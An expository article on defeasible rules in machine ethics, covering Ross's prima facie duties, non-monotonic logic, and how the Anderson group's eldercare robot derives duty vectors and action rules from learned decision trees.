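# Defeasible rules for machine ethics: from situations to actions and the duties they satisfy

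## Duties that can be overridden and rules that allow exceptions

Machine ethics studies how to make the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable, whereas computer ethics mostly concerns how people use machines. One line of work in machine ethics uses defeasible rules to describe the ethical side of a robot's choices. The conclusion of a defeasible rule holds by default, but a reasoner can withdraw it when further information or a stronger rule applies. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) specifies a form for such rules in a robot that cares for elderly people. Given what the robot perceives and one action open to it, each rule states the degree to which that action will presumably satisfy or violate each of seven duties.

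Defeasible rules for machine ethics draw on two older ideas. W. D. Ross (1877–1971), a Scottish philosopher at Oxford, argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties, any of which a stronger one can override. Computer scientists and logicians, mostly since about 1980, have built formal systems for reasoning with rules that have exceptions. The two ideas developed separately and fit together less neatly than the shared term "overriding" suggests.

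### Ross's prima facie duties

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) works through a fuller version of a case that Ross himself used. Someone has promised to meet a friend for coffee, and on the way she comes upon an accident with several victims. She has taken first-aid courses and could keep the victims alive until the paramedics arrive, but staying would break her promise. Hardly anyone doubts that she ought to stay, but philosophers disagree about why.

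As Ross read him, Immanuel Kant held that the duty to keep promises admits no exception for relieving distress, which gives the wrong answer here. G. E. Moore held that the right act is the one that produces the most good. His theory gives the right answer, but Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thought it did so for the wrong reason. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and the two acts have otherwise equal consequences. On Moore's theory, one must break the promise. Ross thought that on reflection we would require a much greater difference to justify breaking it.

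A utilitarian can answer that the other consequences are never equal, because each kept promise strengthens people's trust in promises (by x units, say) and each broken one weakens it (by y). Ross replied that we need only increase the benefit of breaking the promise. Suppose breaking it yields 1,000 + x + y + z units before subtracting the loss of trust, with z as small as we like. Subtracting y leaves 1,000 + x + z, compared with 1,000 + x for keeping the promise, so utilitarianism still requires breaking it for a trivial gain. This reply will persuade only readers who share Ross's view that such a gain doesn't justify breaking a promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes promises, such as one to restring a violin whose owner can never play again, where Ross's opponents seem to explain common opinion better than he does.

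On Ross's account, the woman has two duties at the roadside, one to her friend and one to the victims, and the duty to the victims is weightier in these circumstances. He called each a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. More exactly, an act is a prima facie duty because it belongs to some morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and it would be the agent's actual duty if it belonged to no other such kind. The actual duty, or duty all things considered, depends on everything morally relevant about the act. Ross compared this to the forces on a physical object. Each attracting body gives the object a tendency to move in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together.

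Ross disliked his own term "prima facie" and apologised for it, because it suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas the promise to the friend remains an objective fact throughout. So a duty still exists when another duty overrides it. Ross observed that someone who rightly breaks a promise still feels compunction and ought to make it up to the other person somehow.

His list has seven entries, and he claimed neither completeness nor finality for it:

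- fidelity, which covers keeping promises and, by an implicit promise, telling the truth;
- reparation for one's own earlier wrongs;
- gratitude for services received;
- justice, in the sense of distributing happiness according to merit;
- beneficence, or improving the condition of others;
- self-improvement, in virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence, or not injuring others.

Ross then argued that justice and self-improvement both fall under a general duty to produce as much good as possible, so commentators often attribute five basic duties to him.

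Ross refused to put the prima facie duties in a fixed order. Some usually weigh more than others. Not harming people is stricter than helping them, and promises, reparation and gratitude normally come before general beneficence. But a very great good, such as helping the victims of a serious accident, can outweigh a trivial promise. If the accident were a grazed knee and the promise a serious one, the promise would outweigh the help. The right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness, and Ross saw no general rules for estimating that balance. He held that the general principles are self-evident, much as mathematical axioms are, but that verdicts on particular cases are not certain in this way. He compared reaching a verdict to judging a poem's overall beauty, which nobody deduces from a list of its merits and faults. A careful person can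 perhaps manage with judgment alone, but a programmer who wants a robot to act on Ross's theory has to supply a substitute for it.

### Defeasible inference

In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when any others are added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and much everyday reasoning lacks it. Strasser and Antonelli (2024), in *Non-monotonic Logic*, describe people as reasoning defeasibly when they draw a conclusion but keep the right to retract it on learning more. In their example, which is standard in the field, we are told that Tweety is a bird and infer that Tweety flies, because we know that birds usually fly. When we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we retract that conclusion, although Tweety is still a bird and birds still usually fly.

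Logicians separate the two kinds of rule at work here by the arrow they write. A strict rule (→) has no exceptions: whenever its premises are true, so is its conclusion. A defeasible rule (⇒) supports its conclusion only presumably. Tweety's case needs three rules:

- penguin → bird
- bird ⇒ flies
- penguin → does not fly

If "bird" is the only premise, the second rule yields "flies". If we add "penguin", the third rule also applies and we have to withdraw "flies". An extra premise can change the conclusion because a defeasible rule has a condition that a strict rule lacks. Ray Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, was one of the first formal systems for defeasible reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, a default in this logic allows a conclusion only as long as the conclusion is consistent with what one knows. New knowledge can therefore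 block the default without making any earlier premise false.

A conflict is harder to resolve when both rules are defeasible. If the third rule were only a default (penguins usually do not fly), neither default would be certain enough to override the other, and the system would need another way to choose between them. Many systems assign priorities to rules, commonly ranking the more specific rule higher. Penguins are a kind of bird, so the rule about penguins overrides the rule about birds.

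Preferring the more specific rule does not resolve a puzzle known as the Nixon diamond, named for the shape of its diagram. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans are usually not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Neither group is a kind of the other, so neither rule is more specific. A reasoner who applies the Quaker rule first concludes that Nixon is a pacifist, which blocks the Republican rule. Starting with the Republican rule leads to the opposite conclusion, which is equally well supported. A cautious reasoner will draw no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism, while a bolder one will accept either set of beliefs as defensible, but never both at once. Reaching a single answer requires information that the rules do not contain, for instance that Quaker upbringing predicts people's views on war better than party membership does.

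The roadside case has the same structure. One could write "promised to meet the friend ⇒ go to the café" and "victims need help ⇒ stay", and both rules would have true premises and incompatible conclusions. If Nixon turns out not to be a pacifist, the Quaker rule's conclusion about him was false and can be discarded. But the woman who stays with the victims still has a broken promise to answer for. When a stronger rule defeats a rule that directly concludes what she ought to do, no record of the broken promise remains. The 2018 action rules avoid this loss because their conclusions are rows of numbers, one number for each duty, that record what an action would satisfy and what it would violate, and the actions are compared afterwards.

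### Why the Andersons started from Ross

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, started with Jeremy Bentham's hedonistic utilitarianism rather than with Ross. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes this theory as the one most obviously suited to a computer and explains that their first program, Jeremy, followed it. For each person an action affects, the user enters the likely pleasure or displeasure (from +2 to −2) and its likelihood (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplies the two numbers, adds the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

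The arithmetic is easy, and a machine may well do it more strictly and impartially than a person would, but the results were a problem. On Jeremy's scale, an act that very probably brings great displeasure to one person and great pleasure to five others scores −1.6 + 8 = 6.4, whether or not it wrongs the one. Anderson and colleagues required an ethical theory to be consistent, complete and practical, and to agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They judged that utilitarianism meets the first three requirements but fails the last, since it can permit killing one person to save five. A utilitarian who is willing to revise common opinion will not be persuaded by this objection, but the test is sensible for a machine that has to be acceptable to patients and their doctors. Kant's theory protects rights better, but Anderson and Anderson note in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that theories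 of its type can be accused of ignoring consequences.

Ross's theory has room for both concerns. It is also practical, because a designer can choose duties to suit the field of work and add or drop one when cases show the need. As it stood, however, it met the four requirements less well than utilitarianism had. The theory gives no single answer when one duty favours an act and another opposes it, and Anderson and colleagues feared that an appeal to intuition would let people rationalise whatever they already wanted to do. John Rawls had similarly complained that intuitionism is "but half a conception". Anderson and colleagues therefore kept Ross's plurality of duties and set out to add the missing decision procedure, which a machine learns from cases on which ethicists agree.

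A series of systems followed:

- MedEthEx, which they presented in 2006, advises a health worker whose competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Here the Andersons took their duties from a standard work of medical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who add respect for the patient's autonomy to duties found in Ross.
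- EthEl, described in 2007, carried the same principle over to the care of the elderly. It determines when to remind a patient to take medication, and when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor.
- GenEth, the subject of a journal article in 2018, is a general tool for analysing dilemmas. MedEthEx had started from a fixed set of duties; with GenEth, ethicists and machine work out the relevant features and duties together, case by case.
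- The value driven agent, which the Andersons introduced with Vincent Berenz in 2017, uses a learned principle to select each next action, so that ethical comparison governs the robot's whole routine and not only its occasional dilemmas.

Beishui Liao, of Zhejiang University, then joined the Andersons to describe the value driven agent in logic. They released a first version of the paper in 2018 and a substantially different one in 2019, which covers the same robot but defines action rules differently.

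### The eldercare robot

The robot in both versions keeps an elderly patient company, manages the medication schedule and maintains its own battery charge. It represents the world as a set of perceptions, each either true or false. The 2018 version lists ten. Two record whether the battery is low and whether it is fully charged. Three record whether a medication reminder is due, whether the patient has been reminded and whether the patient has refused. Three cover the patient's activity, namely no interaction, persistent immobility and whether the patient is engaged. The last two record whether the patient has been warned and whether the patient has ignored a warning. A situation marks each perception true or false, which allows 1,024 combinations, though some, such as a battery both low and full, could only come from a faulty reading.

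The robot can take six actions: charge its battery, remind the patient to take the medication, engage the patient, warn a patient who does not comply, notify a human overseer, and seek a task (look for something useful to do).

Seven duties affect the choice, and their order is fixed: keep commitments, stay ready, avoid harm to the patient, do good to the patient, avoid non-interaction, respect the patient's autonomy, and prevent persistent immobility. Keeping commitments, avoiding harm and doing good correspond to Ross's fidelity, non-maleficence and beneficence. His duties of gratitude, reparation, justice and self-improvement have no counterpart of their own. Respect for autonomy comes from medical ethics, and the other three duties come from the robot's job. It must stay ready because it cannot help anyone with a flat battery. It must avoid non-interaction and prevent persistent immobility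 because a patient who sits alone and motionless for hours may need attention.

Four situations (A to D) are enough to show how the rules work. A and B come from the 2018 version, and C and D come from the 2019 version.

In situation A, the battery is low and the other nine perceptions are false. The patient needs nothing in particular, and the robot goes to charge.

Situation B begins with the same reading, but the robot also learns that the battery signal is abnormal. It infers that the battery is probably not low, so it drops the plan to charge and seeks a task. As in the Tweety example, an added premise removes a conclusion, and here it also changes what the robot does.

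In situation C, the battery is full and the patient has refused the medication. The robot warns the patient, which may prevent harm but also intrudes on the patient's autonomy. MedEthEx was designed around the same conflict.

In situation D, the patient refuses again but the robot's battery is low, so staying ready is a stronger reason to charge, even though the patient still has not taken the medicine. The robot also has to work out that it is in this situation, because its sensors at first report the battery as both low and full.

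## What an action rule says about a situation, an action and its duties

In situation A, the robot goes to charge because its battery is low. In their 2018 version, Liao and colleagues divide that decision into two steps. An action rule gives the effect that charging would have on each of the seven duties, and five more rules do the same for the other actions. A learned principle then compares the six results. Each action rule has this form:

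R: p₁, …, pₙ ⇒ α : v(α)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the robot's perceptions, α is one action, and v(α) is that action's duty vector, which has one whole number for each of the seven duties. The rule means that if these perceptions hold, doing α will presumably have the ethical consequences given by v(α).

With the perceptions of situation A filled in, the rule for charging becomes:

battery low, battery not full, no reminder due, patient not reminded, medication not refused, no lack of interaction, patient not persistently immobile, patient not engaged, patient not warned, no warning ignored ⇒ charge : v(charge)

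The second number in v(charge) is +2, which means the rule predicts that charging will strongly satisfy the duty to stay ready. The rule does not require the robot to charge. Another rule with exactly the same premises predicts the effects of notifying the overseer, which would be pointless in A, and both predictions can be true. Several other defeasible logics use rules that state obligations directly, like the roadside rule "victims need help ⇒ stay".

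"Presumably" allows for two kinds of failure. A perception may be wrong, as when the robot's battery signal in situation B turns out to be faulty. Or the perceptions may be right but the action may not have the predicted effect, as when a warning makes a patient more stubborn. Neither failure has to occur for the robot to choose a better action. If it charges when it could have warned the patient, its prediction about the warning may still have been accurate.

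### Situations

The robot builds a situation by taking the perceptions it believes true and marking all the others false. In situation C, four of the ten perceptions are true: a medication reminder is due, the patient has been reminded, the patient has refused, and the battery is full. The other six are negated, such as "battery not low" and "patient not warned".

This method cannot represent "unknown". If the microphone misses a muttered refusal, the situation contains "medication not refused", just as it would if the patient had agreed. Perceptions are also coarse. If the robot's threshold for a low battery were 20%, it would treat 19% and 3% alike, and so would every rule that follows. The advantage is that the designer gets a finite list of situations, with a definite row of numbers for every action in each of them.

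### Duty values and duty vectors

A duty value is a whole number, from −2 to +2 in the eldercare matrices. A positive value means the action satisfies the duty, a negative value means it violates the duty, and zero means it does neither.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, separate the ethically relevant features of an action from the duties to minimise or maximise them. Harm is a feature, and an action that involves harm to degree 1 has a feature value of +1. The duty is to minimise harm, so the same action scores −1 on the duty. For a feature that the agent should maximise, such as respect for autonomy, the two values are the same. The eldercare matrices contain only duty values, so +1 under "avoid harm" always means that the action satisfies that duty.

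The numbers have no unit. A driving example from Anderson and Anderson shows how they are used. A bale of hay lies ahead of a car, another vehicle is close behind and would run into it if it braked suddenly, and there is no room to change lanes. The driver starts to brake. If an automatic system takes control, it scores −1 on preventing a collision and +2 on preventing imminent harm to people. If it leaves the driver in control, it scores −2 on both. Some collision seems unavoidable, and scores of −1 and −2 let the designer record that one is worse than the other. Leaving the driver in control also respects the driver's autonomy (+1), while taking over does not (−1).

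A duty vector lists an action's values in the fixed order of the seven duties, from keeping commitments to preventing immobility. The vector (0, 0, +1, −1, 0, −1, 0) describes an action that reduces harm (third place), forgoes some good (fourth) and intrudes on the patient's autonomy (sixth). Anderson and Anderson hold that nothing else about an action matters ethically. The robot therefore treats two actions with the same vector as ethically equal, however different they look. It is disputed whether one number per duty can capture everything that matters ethically about an action.

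### Action matrices

An action matrix collects the duty vectors of all six actions in one situation. A decision tree, which the project's ethicist trained with examples, supplies the numbers. In the 2018 version, Liao and colleagues give this matrix for situation B, where the robot has rejected the low-battery signal and the patient needs nothing in particular:

| Situation B (2018) | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Avoid harm | Do good | Avoid non-interaction | Respect autonomy | Prevent immobility |
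|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Charging scores +1 on staying ready here and +2 in situation A, where the robot believes its battery is low, because charging matters more when the battery is low. A duty value therefore depends on the situation as well as the action.

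The "avoid harm" column contains only zeros, since nobody in B is at risk. Warning and notifying still score below zero on autonomy, because each intrudes on a patient who has done nothing to prompt it. Notifying the overseer scores −2 and warning scores −1, which is plausible because a warning lets the patient decide what to do next, whereas a notification involves a third person.

In the "do good" column, seeking a task scores +1 and every other action scores −1, even though reminding and engaging a patient sound like good deeds. The matrix records only the scores, but a likely reason is that a robot looking for a task is available for whatever comes up, unlike one busy with a single job.

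Situation D, from the 2019 version by Liao and colleagues, has more at stake, because the patient has refused the medication and the battery is low. Every action scores 0 on avoiding non-interaction and on preventing immobility, so the table leaves out those two columns:

| Situation D (2019) | Keep commitments | Stay ready | Avoid harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | +2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
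| Remind | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

In the "avoid harm" column, warning and notifying score +1 because either may lead the patient to take the medicine. The other four actions score −1, presumably because they leave the refusal unchanged. Warning scores −1 on autonomy because the robot says it will notify an overseer if the patient keeps refusing, which puts pressure on the patient's own choice. The same action can therefore score +1 on one duty and −1 on another without inconsistency.

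In D, reminding and engaging the patient score −2 on staying ready, compared with −1 in B, because they drain a battery that is already low. Every action scores 0 for non-interaction and immobility in both situations. The patient has not been alone or motionless for long, so no action can help satisfy those duties.

In situation C, the patient has refused and the battery is full. Warning has the same vector as in D. Charging has the vector (0, +1, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0), which differs from D only in the value for staying ready. This value is still positive because a robot on its charger stays ready even when its battery is full. Charging scores one point higher in D, but the robot warns the patient in both situations because, according to Liao and colleagues, the rules for D are the same as those for C apart from the label of the situation.

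The robot's learned principle chooses between actions by comparing them duty by duty. It does not add up each row and pick the highest total, as Jeremy, the Andersons' utilitarian program, did with pleasure and displeasure. Totals would often not settle the choice. In C, charging and warning both add up to −1, and the robot warns. In B, charging and seeking a task both add up to 0, and the robot seeks a task.

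### How many rules there are

The 2018 rules list every perception in the premises, including those irrelevant to the action. Each situation therefore yields six rules, one for each action, even the unattractive ones. A complete set covering all 1,024 possible situations would contain 6,144 rules.

Many of these rules could never apply to a working robot. The battery is both low and full in 256 of the situations. If we also assume that a patient cannot refuse medication before a reminder or ignore a warning that nobody gave, only 432 situations remain, with 2,592 rules. The robot would not need to store these rules, because in the scheme of Liao and colleagues a program generates them at run time, six at a time, by translating the current situation and its matrix.

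The long list of premises makes the rules exact but not very informative. The rule for charging in A includes both "no warning ignored" and "battery low", although only the second seems to matter. Liao and colleagues explain the robot's choice in A by mentioning only the low battery and the +2 for staying ready. Most people would want that explanation, but the rule does not single out the low battery, so someone has to know which of the ten perceptions made the difference. The 2018 version gives an example of an explanation but does not formally define one.

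### The 2019 rule

The second version changes what a rule connects. An action rule now has the form:

α ← v_S(α)

In words, the 2019 rule is "Do α if its duty vector in situation S is acceptable." It leads from the duty vector to the action, whereas the 2018 rule led from perceptions to a prediction about duties. Perceptions enter the 2019 rule only through the small S, which identifies the situation that produced the vector.

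The 2018 rules used a defeasible arrow. In 2019 Liao and colleagues used deductive rules, which have no exceptions, and treated the acceptance of a vector as an assumption that the system can give up. These rules are therefore defeasible only indirectly. If another action has a better vector according to the principle, the system stops accepting the first vector and no longer has a reason to perform the first action.

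This version also gives no rule to an action that satisfies no duty, unless no available action satisfies any. In D, reminding and engaging have no positive numbers in their rows, so only charging, warning, notifying and seeking a task get rules. The same four get rules in C. If the 2019 test were applied to the matrix for B, only charging and seeking a task would get rules.

The omission doesn't matter in D, because charging scores at least as well as reminding or engaging on every duty. But in another situation, the test could exclude the best action. Suppose one action affects no duty, so its row has seven zeros, while every alternative slightly satisfies one duty and seriously violates another. The harmless action would get no rule, although it might well be the best choice. The 2018 form avoids this risk by keeping all six actions.

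The 2019 form does, however, remove an ambiguity in the 2018 form, where a conclusion such as "Warn : v(warn)" is both a prediction and a candidate for action. As predictions, the six conclusions for A are compatible, because charging would have one set of effects and warning another. But the 2018 system treats any two of them as conflicting, because the robot can select only one action. When the system selects charging, it rejects the whole conclusion about warning, although nobody has shown the prediction to be false. The 2019 rule expresses the action and its vector separately, and the system instead rejects the claim that the vector is acceptable.

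The 2019 separation makes explanations less direct. In C, its explanation for the warning is that reducing harm to degree 1 outweighs a degree of good forgone and a degree of autonomy lost. This leaves out the patient's refusal of the medicine, which is the first thing a nurse or a relative would want to know, and which can only be recovered by going back from the vector to the situation. The 2018 rule includes the refusal among its premises, though mixed with nine other perceptions. The 2018 premises are therefore a better starting point for explaining a decision to a person, although the 2019 separation is cleaner for computing which action wins.

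### From sensors to a chosen action

The robot predates both versions of the rules. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, describes how it turns sensor input into perceptions and perceptions into an action matrix, then applies the principle to the matrix to choose an action, which its motors carry out.

The robot gets battery level, movement and the patient's spoken replies from its sensors, while people supply other facts, such as the medication schedule, in advance. It reduces these data to the ten true-or-false perceptions. The decision tree takes those perceptions and returns a matrix. The principle then sorts the six actions by ethical preference, and the robot performs the highest-ranked one. When the perceptions change, it repeats the sequence. The developers reported that an earlier build made roughly ten decisions a second.

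Anderson and colleagues work through one such decision, using a matrix in which reminding the patient has the vector (+1, −1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0) and the other five actions all score −1 on keeping commitments. That pattern fits a moment when a reminder is due, since doing anything else would break the robot's commitment to give it. Charging scores +1 on staying ready, and seeking a task scores +1 on doing good, but the principle ranks reminding first. In B, where no reminder is due, reminding scores −1 on keeping commitments.

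The physical robot, a NAO (a small commercial humanoid), runs three layers of software. The ethical layer contains the perceptions, the matrix and the principle. Playful organises the robot's behaviours, and NAOqi is the NAO's own operating software. The ethical layer receives ten truth values and returns the name of an action, so it never deals with motors or camera images.

The number of duties has varied over the project. Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values* describes a program with three duties (minimise harm, maximise good and respect the patient's autonomy), so its duty vector would have three numbers. Vincent Berenz, of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, put the program into a NAO robot. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) gives a fuller account, covering the method in both a simulated robot and a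 real one. A simulation can supply any combination of perceptions directly, including rare ones, whereas a physical robot has to obtain them from a real room and a real voice.

A successful run on the NAO is evidence that the robot's parts work together to turn sensor data into perceptions, produce a matrix and act on the result while the situation still holds. The robot would run just as smoothly with a different score for a warning's effect on autonomy, so a successful run is not evidence that −1 is the right one. Anderson and colleagues' slides on the robot contain no success rate, count of runs or results from elderly patients.

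The demonstrated robot used the decision tree and the principle directly, without reasoning from action rules. Liao and colleagues write in 2019 that the existing version could not explain why it took an action, and they devised the rules to make its implicit knowledge explicit. The demonstrations therefore support the system that the rules describe, while the support for the rules themselves comes from the formal argument in the two papers.

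## How rules are extracted from a learned decision tree

The duty values in an action rule come from a decision tree, a learned classifier that tests one perception at a time until it reaches an output. The project's ethicist scored some situations by hand, and a learning algorithm extended those scores to the rest. Each situation's matrix has 42 numbers (six actions by seven duties), so scoring all 1,024 situations by hand would have required 43,008 judgments. Scoring only the 432 that could arise in practice would still have required 18,144.

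Each training example pairs one situation with its full action matrix. Liao and colleagues identify the algorithm as ID3 in their 2018 version. In 2019 they describe the tree more generally, as abstracted from the ethicist's examples of inputs and outputs, and they don't report the number of examples or the tree itself. The slides by Anderson and colleagues list the tree's inputs and show one of its outputs, but not its tests. The trees below are therefore illustrations built from published scores, and the robot's own tree may look quite different.

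The principle that ranks the robot's actions comes from a separate set of cases. Anderson and colleagues want those cases to reflect a consensus of ethicists, while the tree's examples came from the project's own ethicist.

### How ID3 builds a tree

J. R. Quinlan, an Australian computer scientist, described ID3 in a 1986 article, *Induction of Decision Trees*. The algorithm starts with all the examples in one group and works as follows:

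1. If every example in the group has the same output, make a leaf that returns that output.
2. Otherwise, find the perception that tells most about the output, and test it.
3. Divide the group into the examples where that perception is true and those where it is false, and start again at step 1 with each part.

If no perceptions are left to test and the outputs still differ, the leaf returns the most common output. This can happen when the ethicist has distinctions in mind that the perceptions do not capture, such as how much charge a low battery has left.

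To find the most informative perception, ID3 uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If a fraction p₁ of the examples in group X has one output, p₂ another, and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H(X) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A group with a single output has entropy 0. A group divided equally between two outputs has entropy 1, and one spread equally over all five duty values from −2 to +2 has entropy of about 2.32. The information gain of a perception q is the amount by which testing it reduces entropy on average:

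Gain(X, q) = H(X) − (|X_true| / |X|) H(X_true) − (|X_false| / |X|) H(X_false)

Here |X| is the number of examples in X, and X_true and X_false are the subsets of X in which q is true and false, respectively. ID3 tests the perception with the largest gain and does not revise that choice later. The method is fast and usually produces a fairly small tree, though not always the smallest. A perception that matters only in combination with another can have almost no gain by itself, so ID3 may test a less relevant perception first.

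### A tree for four situations

Situations A to D form a training set small enough to work through by hand. The two outputs to learn are how far charging satisfies the duty to stay ready and how far warning satisfies the duty to avoid harm. The other five perceptions are false in all four situations, and the table leaves out the extra "battery abnormal" signal in B and D.

| Situation | Low battery | Fully charged | Reminder due | Reminded | Refused | Charge: stay ready | Warn: avoid harm |
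|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no | no | +2 | 0 |
| B | no | no | no | no | no | +1 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | +1 | +1 |
| D | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | +2 | +1 |

For charging, two examples have the value +2 and two have +1, so the entropy is 1 bit. Testing "low battery" puts A and D in one group and B and C in the other. The examples within each group have the same value, so both groups have zero entropy and the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

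Testing "refused" puts A with B and C with D. Each pair still contains one +2 and one +1, so the gain is 0. Testing "fully charged" isolates C but leaves A, B and D with two values of +2 and one of +1, an entropy of about 0.918. Those three make up three-quarters of the examples, so the gain is 1 − 0.75 × 0.918, or about 0.31 bits.

ID3 therefore tests "low battery" and stops, because both resulting groups are uniform. The tree has one test and two leaves, and it matches common sense.

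The same four situations give a worse result for warning. The values are 0, 0, +1 and +1, again with an entropy of 1 bit. "Refused", "reminder due" and "reminded" all predict these values perfectly and gain 1 bit each, because all three are true in C and D and false in A and B. ID3 uses no ethical knowledge to break the tie. An implementation that breaks ties by choosing the perception that Liao and colleagues list first would test "reminder due".

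A person would choose to test for the refusal, since a warning can prevent harm only if the patient is going without the medicine. A tree that tests "reminder due" instead gives warning a score of +1 as soon as the tablet is due, before the robot has mentioned it to the patient. Both trees reproduce all four training examples, but they return different scores in 216 of the 432 possible situations.

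A fifth example can settle part of the question. The matrix on the slides by Anderson and colleagues appears to describe a moment when "reminder due" is the only true perception, though the slide does not mark which perceptions are true. In this "reminder moment", warning scores 0 on avoiding harm. If we add it to the four examples, the gain for "reminder due" falls to about 0.42 bits, while the gain for "reminded" and for "refused" is about 0.97 bits.

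"Reminded" and "refused" are still tied, and they give different results for any patient whom the robot has reminded and who has not refused, which is the case in 144 of the 432 situations. To break the tie, the ethicist would have to score a patient who has just heard the reminder and is reaching for the glass. A designer could list the situations in which equally good trees give different results and ask the ethicist about those first. This would make better use of the ethicist's time than scoring more situations in which the tied perceptions are all true or all false.

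### From paths to rules

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf becomes a rule. The tests along the path are the premises and the leaf is the conclusion. The tree for charging yields two:

- battery not low ⇒ charge : stay ready +1
- low battery ⇒ charge : stay ready +2

Rules obtained this way never conflict. Every test has two answers and a situation fixes which one holds, so each situation follows exactly one path to one leaf. The two rules cover 512 situations each, and together they cover all 1,024. They use a defeasible arrow because the score is only presumably right, not because the tree requires one.

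We can also write the pair as a default with an exception:

- ⇒ charge : stay ready +1
- low battery ⇒ charge : stay ready +2

The first rule now has no premises, so it applies in every situation and conflicts with the second rule whenever the battery is low. To produce the same outputs as before, the reasoner has to prefer the more specific rule, as it does with penguins and birds. Without that preference, it would derive both +1 and +2 in situation A.

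The tree does not determine which value should be the default. Here each value covers half of the situations, but +1 is the natural choice because a robot that is working properly spends most of its day with an adequate battery. The default form is also closer to how a carer would describe charging, as mildly useful in general and more useful when the battery is low.

The advantage grows with larger tables. Take B's matrix, from the 2018 version, as the default for all 42 duty values. The other three complete matrices discussed so far, which are C and D from the 2019 version and the reminder moment from the slides, then follow from three sets of exceptions:

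- If the battery is low, three values for staying ready change. Charging rises from +1 to +2, and reminding and engaging fall from −1 to −2.
- If the patient has refused the medication, the "avoid harm" column changes from zeros to +1 for warning and notifying and −1 for the other four actions.
- If a reminder is due and the patient has not been reminded, the "keep commitments" column changes to +1 for reminding and −1 for everything else.

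Situation D needs the first two sets together, and they reproduce its matrix exactly. So 42 default values and 15 exceptions are enough to reproduce four matrices containing 168 numbers. The fit also suggests that the ethicist's scores changed little between the 2017 slides and the 2019 version, although the definition of an action rule changed.

The compact form also applies to situations outside these four. If a reminder is due and the battery is low, it implies that both sets of exceptions apply and neither affects the other. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the four matrices. An ethicist might think that a robot breaks its commitments less seriously by going to charge when its battery is low, and that judgment would need its own exception.

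### Why the 2018 rules copy the whole situation

The 2018 rules of Liao and colleagues list all ten perceptions, so they do not follow the paths of the tree. For the single score in the charging example, copying the whole situation into each rule gives 1,024 rules instead of two path rules, with half ending in +1 and half in +2.

Both methods return the same score for a given situation, so the robot does the same thing with either one. But a reader can learn different things from the rules. The path rule for situation A contains only "low battery", while the copied rule does not single out that perception.

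Copying has practical advantages. The program needs only the tree's output, so it would work equally well if the designers replaced the tree with a neural network or a table. Copying also preserves contradictory readings. If a faulty sensor reports the battery as both low and fully charged, the copied rule lists both perceptions, whereas the path rule mentions only the low battery because the tree checks nothing further.

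The 2019 rules are further from the tree, because they begin with the duty vector and leave implicit the tests that produced it. Yet Liao and colleagues list the relation between perceptions and actions, which the tree determines, among the knowledge that remains implicit in the robot. They contrast their work with that of Shih, Choi and Darwiche, who turned a different kind of classifier, the Bayesian network, into an equivalent symbolic function. That work translates the link between features and classification, whereas Liao and colleagues chose to translate other parts of the robot's knowledge. Path rules would make the tree's tests explicit. In situation C, they could trace the +1 for warning to the patient's refusal, provided that the tree had tested the refusal and not one of the perceptions tied with it.

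### Premises that a rule can do without

Path rules are shorter than copied rules, but they can still contain unnecessary conditions. For example, the value of reminding for the duty to keep commitments is −1 in B, C and D and +1 in the reminder moment, which gives an entropy of about 0.81 bits. Splitting on either "reminded" or "refused" gains about 0.31 bits. Splitting on "reminder due" gains only 0.12 bits, because a reminder is also due in C and D, where the robot has already given it.

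Suppose ID3 takes "reminded", the earlier of the two tied perceptions in the list. If the patient has been reminded, the tree returns −1. If not, B and the reminder moment are still mixed, and now "reminder due" separates them. The three paths are:

- reminded ⇒ remind : keep commitments −1
- not reminded, reminder not due ⇒ remind : keep commitments −1
- not reminded, reminder due ⇒ remind : keep commitments +1

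The second rule has an unnecessary premise, "not reminded". If no reminder is due, the tree returns −1 whether or not the patient has been reminded, so "reminder not due" is sufficient. The rule includes "not reminded" only because ID3 tested it first. Including it in an explanation would mislead, since it suggests that a reminder would be inappropriate because the patient has not had one.

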